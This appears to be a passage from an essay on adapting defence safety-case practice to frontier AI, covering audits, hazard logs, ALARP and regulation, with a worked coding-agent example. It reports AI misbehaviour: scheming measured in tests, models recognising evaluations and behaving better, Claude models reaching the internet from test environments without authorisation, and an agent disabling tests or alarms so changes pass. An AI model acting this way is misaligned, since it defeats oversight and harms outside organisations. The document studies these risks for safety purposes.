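Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The unused veto still matters because readers cannot know whether a harsher review would have been published.

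A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

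In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak and relied partly on the model's uneventful record in use. The aircraft's long uneventful service also reassured the engineers who wrote the Nimrod safety case. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. A British safety auditor would be stricter and reject a weak safety argument even if they suspected that its conclusion was true.

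Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help protect against chemical and biological misuse, then raised an earlier risk rating. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the earlier rating had relied on protection that was partly missing.

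### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three authors, also co-wrote the 2020 review that found little research on whether safety cases work.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that people writing frontier safety cases usually start with a finished model and look for evidence that it is safe to release. In defence and aviation, engineers begin the safety case during design and keep it up to date until the equipment leaves service. The researchers point out that airlines can trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. A frontier developer could similarly record why it removed certain material from the training data, or why it chose a design whose reasoning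 people can read.

This criticism is fair, and it explains why the DeepMind reviewers wanted evidence about the company's processes as well as its model. But process evidence has the same limitation here as for the truck's detector, so development records would strengthen the test results but could not replace them.

Feakins and colleagues also found evidence presented without an argument linking it to the claim. In one published framework, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is followed directly by test results, with no explanation of why a model that fails the tests poses no risk. No limited set of tests could support such an absolute claim. The missing step might be, for example, that any model capable of a novel attack would solve at least one of the test problems, but readers can challenge that step only if it is written down.

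Their third concern is hazard analysis. Many frontier cases start with one or two catastrophes chosen in advance, then test for the abilities involved. A safety engineer would first describe the system and its surroundings, then work out how it could cause harm. The high threshold for catastrophe makes hazard analysis harder. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. Under the usual definition, it is a hazard whenever it can lead to harm, however severe the harm is. Smaller incidents would then count as warnings about larger ones.

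OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, reported a training method that cut scheming in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. A defence engineer would treat that as risk reduction and ask a named person to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test for such decisions, including those where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. ALARP does not remove that difficulty, because if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer could never stop trying to reduce it further.

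Their most general argument is about why developers should use safety cases at all. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justified the method by its record in dangerous industries, but a company that leaves out the hazard analysis, the work during development and the formal acceptance of risk is using a different method and cannot rely on that record. The argument is sound, but the record itself is thin. Developers have better reason to adopt a practice if they can explain which mistakes it would catch.

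### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. His objection resembles Leveson's point about confirmation bias, which commercial pressure makes worse when a release depends on the argument.

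Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. In their view, a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and a document written at the end to justify a release is what Haddon-Cave called paper safety. They are right that writing a safety case and collecting evidence about risk can support each other. However, defining a good safety case does not give anyone a reason to write one, and the Nimrod safety case ended up as paper safety even though it was compulsory.

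Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical answer, which is to have outsiders argue the opposite. Their review found objections that DeepMind had missed or left unresolved, which was possible because DeepMind had written down its reasoning. Greenblatt's alternative also has a drawback, because a collection of test results without an argument would have been harder to challenge, since each reader could have interpreted the results differently.

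The risk report meets part of his objection, because its conclusion is not fixed in advance. Anthropic could raise its misalignment rating in August and still publish a complete report, whereas a team whose only task was to show that the models were safe would have had to report failure. But a company preparing its next release still has good reason to prefer a rating of "low" to "moderate", because "low" is more reassuring.

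## Which defence practices carry over to frontier models

Practices that work in defence depend on conditions that may not hold at a frontier developer. The truck's auditor, for example, is useful because the Ministry of Defence can refuse the truck if the auditor finds a serious fault. Nobody outside a frontier company normally has the power to block a model for that reason.

### What is different about frontier models

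Any of a frontier developer's millions of customers can decline to use a model, but none can stop its release. A government or large company that buys a model for its own staff is closer to the ministry's position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends writing audit requirements into public procurement, with especially strong ones for areas such as health and defence.

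A general-purpose model also has no fixed set of uses to analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because software is hazardous only in a particular role. By the same logic, a company that builds a model into a product must do most of the hazard analysis, and the model's developer can supply only general claims to support it. Rare failures matter more when a model is widely used. If one conversation in 100 million leads to a serious injury and people hold a billion conversations a day, ten people a day will be seriously hurt.

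A new frontier model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, whereas a retrained person detector still only finds people. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is the EU's voluntary guide to complying with part of its AI Act. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Defence contractors do not have to make a similar forecast about a truck's abilities.

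Models may also recognise tests. By the zero-failure formula, about 3,000 test tasks with no misbehaviour support a claim that a model misbehaves on fewer than one task in 1,000. But if the model recognises nine in ten of those tasks as tests and behaves well for that reason, only about 300 provide evidence about ordinary use. Those 300 support only a claim of fewer than one in 100, and the team may not know which tasks they are.

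The people a frontier model puts at risk may have no connection with its developer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A decision to accept the risk made just before release would have come too late for those organisations. Frontier developers should therefore follow the US military's rule of accepting a risk before anyone faces it, including in hazardous tests and internal use.

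### Defence systems in open environments

A defence engineer could object that the truck is an unusually simple example. A navy may link ships, aircraft and drones from several suppliers, replace them one at a time, and operate them among civilian traffic while an enemy tries to confuse them. Nobody can list every situation such a "system of systems" will face either.

A safety case does not necessarily need a closed environment, because engineers can plan for conditions they cannot list in full. Nuclear engineers, for example, use "design basis events", which are justified worst cases that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss doing the same for AI, but warn that it may be difficult to list events that cover enough of the possibilities.

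However, the navy can still refuse a component, freeze its version, limit what it operates and order crews to switch it off. A frontier developer has the same control over a model that only its own staff use, less once the public has access, and very little once people can download the weights. Defence practices therefore transfer best to internal use, and less well the more widely a developer distributes a model.

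### Who accepts the risk and who appoints the auditor

A named person outside the development team can accept risk responsibly only if they have the power to stop the activity and the means to make it safer. A developer can give an employee both. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU code already requires companies to assign responsibility for owning, overseeing and assuring systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most advanced models. Developers should adopt the practice of naming a person to accept risk, and have that person report to the board rather than the head of the product. Because the employee would still depend on a company that earns money from the release, developers should not describe the employee's acceptance of the risk as outside approval.

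An auditor can be frank when the developer does not decide whether to rehire them. The Ministry of Defence can appoint the truck's auditor itself, whereas frontier developers usually choose their own. A law Illinois passed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out shareholdings, but the developer still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry.

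Developers should adopt the defence arrangement, but someone has to take the ministry's role. An independent committee of the board could appoint the auditor now, though a public body would be better. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. A legislature could use a similar fee to pay auditors.

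### Hazard logs, scope and expiry

A hazard log is most useful when it starts early enough for engineers to change the design. Frontier developers can start one that early because they control training from the first day.

An example from Feakins and colleagues shows what an early log could record. A model may learn about chemical and biological weapons because its training data is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse many dangerous requests, and further safeguards reduce the remaining risk. But the feedback training can also make the model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with its users. A log that started at release might list the safeguards without recording that one of them had created a new hazard.

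Developers should adopt the log and set points at which they reopen it and check the model for new abilities. The EU code uses such "trigger points" for quick tests during a model's life. Developers can base them on elapsed time, computing power used in training, or the number of people with access.

Stating a purpose, an environment and an expiry is practical when someone controls where the system is deployed. Developers have that control over internal use. For a public release, they cannot state a single purpose, but they can state the conditions their evidence covers, such as the model version, its tools, its safeguards and who may use it.

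It is usually better for a safety case to expire when a specified event occurs than on a fixed date. If the tests covered a model without internet access, the safety case should lapse as soon as the company gives the model a web browser. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, because some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the EU code, companies must reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. The requirement to reassess sooner matters more, since a company may release several models in a year.

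### Searching for counter-evidence and getting access to it

Frontier developers have far more material to search for counter-evidence than the truck's team, because so many people use their models. It is harder to ensure that the searchers want to find it, because a serious finding can delay a release that their colleagues have worked on for months. Developers should adopt the duty to search for counter-evidence, but give the work to people whose pay does not depend on release dates.

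Developers also need to protect employees who report problems. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against employees who disclose violations of its law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting process. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU code called for a dedicated reporting channel because of gaps in existing protections.

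The Ministry of Defence can write access to evidence into a contract before it pays. Most outside reviewers of frontier models have no such leverage. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Trade secrets justify some limits, but reviewers could examine sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Barrett and colleagues sensibly add that when a developer withholds evidence, it should state that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Large buyers can put these terms in their contracts now, but other people who face the risk will need a law to secure them.

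### Risk grades and baselines without data

A risk matrix works when a team has some basis for estimating how likely a harm is. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by frontier models on which to base that estimate. The severity categories in the US matrix are also too broad, because a fatal truck collision and a pandemic would both count as Catastrophic.

For rare catastrophes, developers should state a range of probabilities and explain where it comes from, rather than use a risk matrix. A matrix is still useful for common, limited failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, because a company can count them. The US rule that unfinished software analysis counts as a risk in itself also deserves wider use, since it does not depend on guessing a probability.

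Comparing a new system with an existing one requires a measured baseline. Human programmers might provide one for a coding model, but no existing system provides one for the danger that a model will help someone make a new weapon. The EU code includes a version of this comparison. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, a company can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code.

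That exemption saves work when two models are nearly identical. But if a company compared each new model only with the previous one, small differences could add up. After ten successive models, each 10% riskier than the one before, the latest would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Developers should therefore compare a new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated, and should not claim equivalence if no such baseline exists.

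### Process, profit and templates

Careful development is good evidence of safety only if earlier products of the same process turned out to be safe. Frontier developers change their methods too often to have much of a record. Feakins and colleagues suggest creating a frontier-model equivalent of safety integrity levels, which other industries use to specify how much a safety function must reduce risk. They acknowledge long-standing doubts about these levels. The idea is worth trying if each level requires a measured result, but requiring only a list of tasks would repeat the main weakness of the US software tables.

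Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for grading how thoroughly an auditor has checked a company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A high level would not mean that a model is safe, since a thorough audit could conclude that it is dangerous.

ALARP depends on an honest comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $30 million of expected harm to the public but delay a release by a month, costing the developer $100 million in profit. The developer's cost is more than three times the public benefit. But if $80 million of that profit would go to rival companies, the cost to society is about $20 million, and the safeguard is worth having even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

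Developers should keep the test but should not have the final say on it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe tolerability as a social and political question that depends on who takes the risk and who gets the benefit. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the workplace safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. Frontier developers could at least publish their calculations and let someone else decide what counts as a cost.

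Templates help when a knowledgeable person uses them to find gaps. METR (2025) published a ready-made safety framework, drawn mainly from the EU code, with example wording and blank sections. It could save a small developer weeks of work, but it could also let a company produce a respectable-looking document without much thought, as the Nimrod team did. Reviewers can check for this by replacing the company's name with a rival's. If every sentence would still be true, the document contains no evidence about this company's models.

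### Outside checks in December 2026

Three arrangements now give outsiders some role in checking frontier developers: the EU code, the voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and the Illinois law.

| | EU code | US accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Voluntary | Binding, with audits from 2028 |
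| Who judges the risk acceptable | The developer, by its own criteria | The developer | The developer |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions | External auditor of the company's controls | Annual audit of compliance and internal controls |
| Who appoints the checker | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the results | The EU's AI Office | A committee of the company's board | The state, with a redacted version for the public |

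The EU has the strongest powers. The law firm BCLP says developers who follow the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it. The European Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall is the nearest equivalent to refusing delivery, but it comes after people have started using the model and cannot retrieve weights they have already downloaded.

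The AI Office also needs enough staff to read what it receives. The safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and in 2025 its drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that the AI Act's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training, might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

The six companies in the US accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check the controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

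- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- It will also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by 31 January to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan also points out that they have no deadline, so a board committee could hold its first review without any audit results. In the text quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a control can operate as the company intended and still be too weak.

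The Illinois audits have a similar limit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes them as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

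The US government has also asked companies for early access to some models, under an order Trump signed in June 2026. The order sets a voluntary review period of 30 days, down from 90 in a previous version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Under all these arrangements, outsiders can check a developer's work, but the developer still decides before release whether the risk is acceptable.

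### An acceptance decision for a coding agent

A company that uses a frontier model internally can come much closer to the defence arrangement. For example, a hypothetical online retailer wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent, which runs on an outside supplier's model, reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change. The retailer expects 20,000 changes a year and wants to deploy them without a programmer approving each one.

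The head of operations will decide, because she answers for outages and does not manage the programmers who want the agent. An independent committee of the board appoints an auditor. The supplier's contract gives both of them access to its test results and guarantees that the same version of the model will stay available for six months.

The safety case covers one version of the model, a fixed list of tools, and the retailer's website and payment system. It expires after six months, or sooner if anyone changes the model or gives the agent a new tool or permission. The hazard log starts with five entries.

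| Hazard | Control |
|---|---|
| A faulty change stops customers from ordering | Each change goes to 1% of servers first, and conventional software reverses it if errors rise |
| The agent deletes customer records | It has no permission to delete them |
| The agent enters another organisation's systems | It has no connection outside the retailer's network |
| The agent disables a test or alarm so that its change will pass | It cannot edit tests or alarms |
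| Reviewers approve changes they have not read | Each reviewer handles at most 16 changes a day |

The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures show why the first hazard matters. Disabling an alarm may do no immediate harm, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a model could weaken safeguards in ways a later model exploits. The last hazard reflects their concern that AI systems may produce more than people can realistically review. The agent would submit about 80 changes each working day, so one reviewer would have six minutes per change and five reviewers would have half an hour per change.

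In a trial, programmers checked 3,000 of the agent's changes before they went into service and found none that would have caused a serious outage. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than one change in 1,000 would cause one. At 20,000 changes a year, that allows up to 20 serious outages a year. The retailer's programmers cause about two in the same number of changes, so the trial cannot show that the agent is as safe as they are. Showing that would take about 30,000 changes with none that would cause a serious outage, or a year and a half of work, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

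Releasing changes in stages helps more than a longer trial. The team plants 59 faults in test changes, and the conventional software catches them all, which supports a claim that it misses at most 5% of such faults. The limit of 20 outages a year then falls to 5% of 20, or one. However, the team can be only about 90% confident that both the original limit and the 5% miss rate hold, and the planted faults must resemble the agent's real ones. The result also doesn't prove that the agent is safer than the programmers, because staged release would prevent most of their outages too.

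The head of operations then applies the ALARP test. A serious outage costs £300,000, including customers' losses. Staged release costs £200,000 a year and could prevent up to 19 outages, so she requires it. Five reviewers would cost £400,000 a year and prevent at most one more outage. Their cost is more than the benefit but not grossly more, so she requires them as well.

She approves the agent for use on the website for six months under these conditions. She refuses to let it change the payment system, because staged release can reverse a faulty change but not payments already sent. She also records the remaining risk that the agent recognised the trial and behaved better than it otherwise would. She accepts this risk because the limits on the agent's permissions do not depend on its behaviour. Any attempt to get around those limits will count as counter-evidence, and the agent will be suspended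 until someone outside the programming team has investigated.

If reviewers find no serious fault in the next 10,000 changes, the retailer can claim that fewer than about one change in 4,300 has a serious fault. Full review could then save at most about £70,000 a year, and the head of operations could reasonably judge the cost of full review grossly disproportionate to that saving. If the supplier has replaced the model in the meantime, the count restarts.
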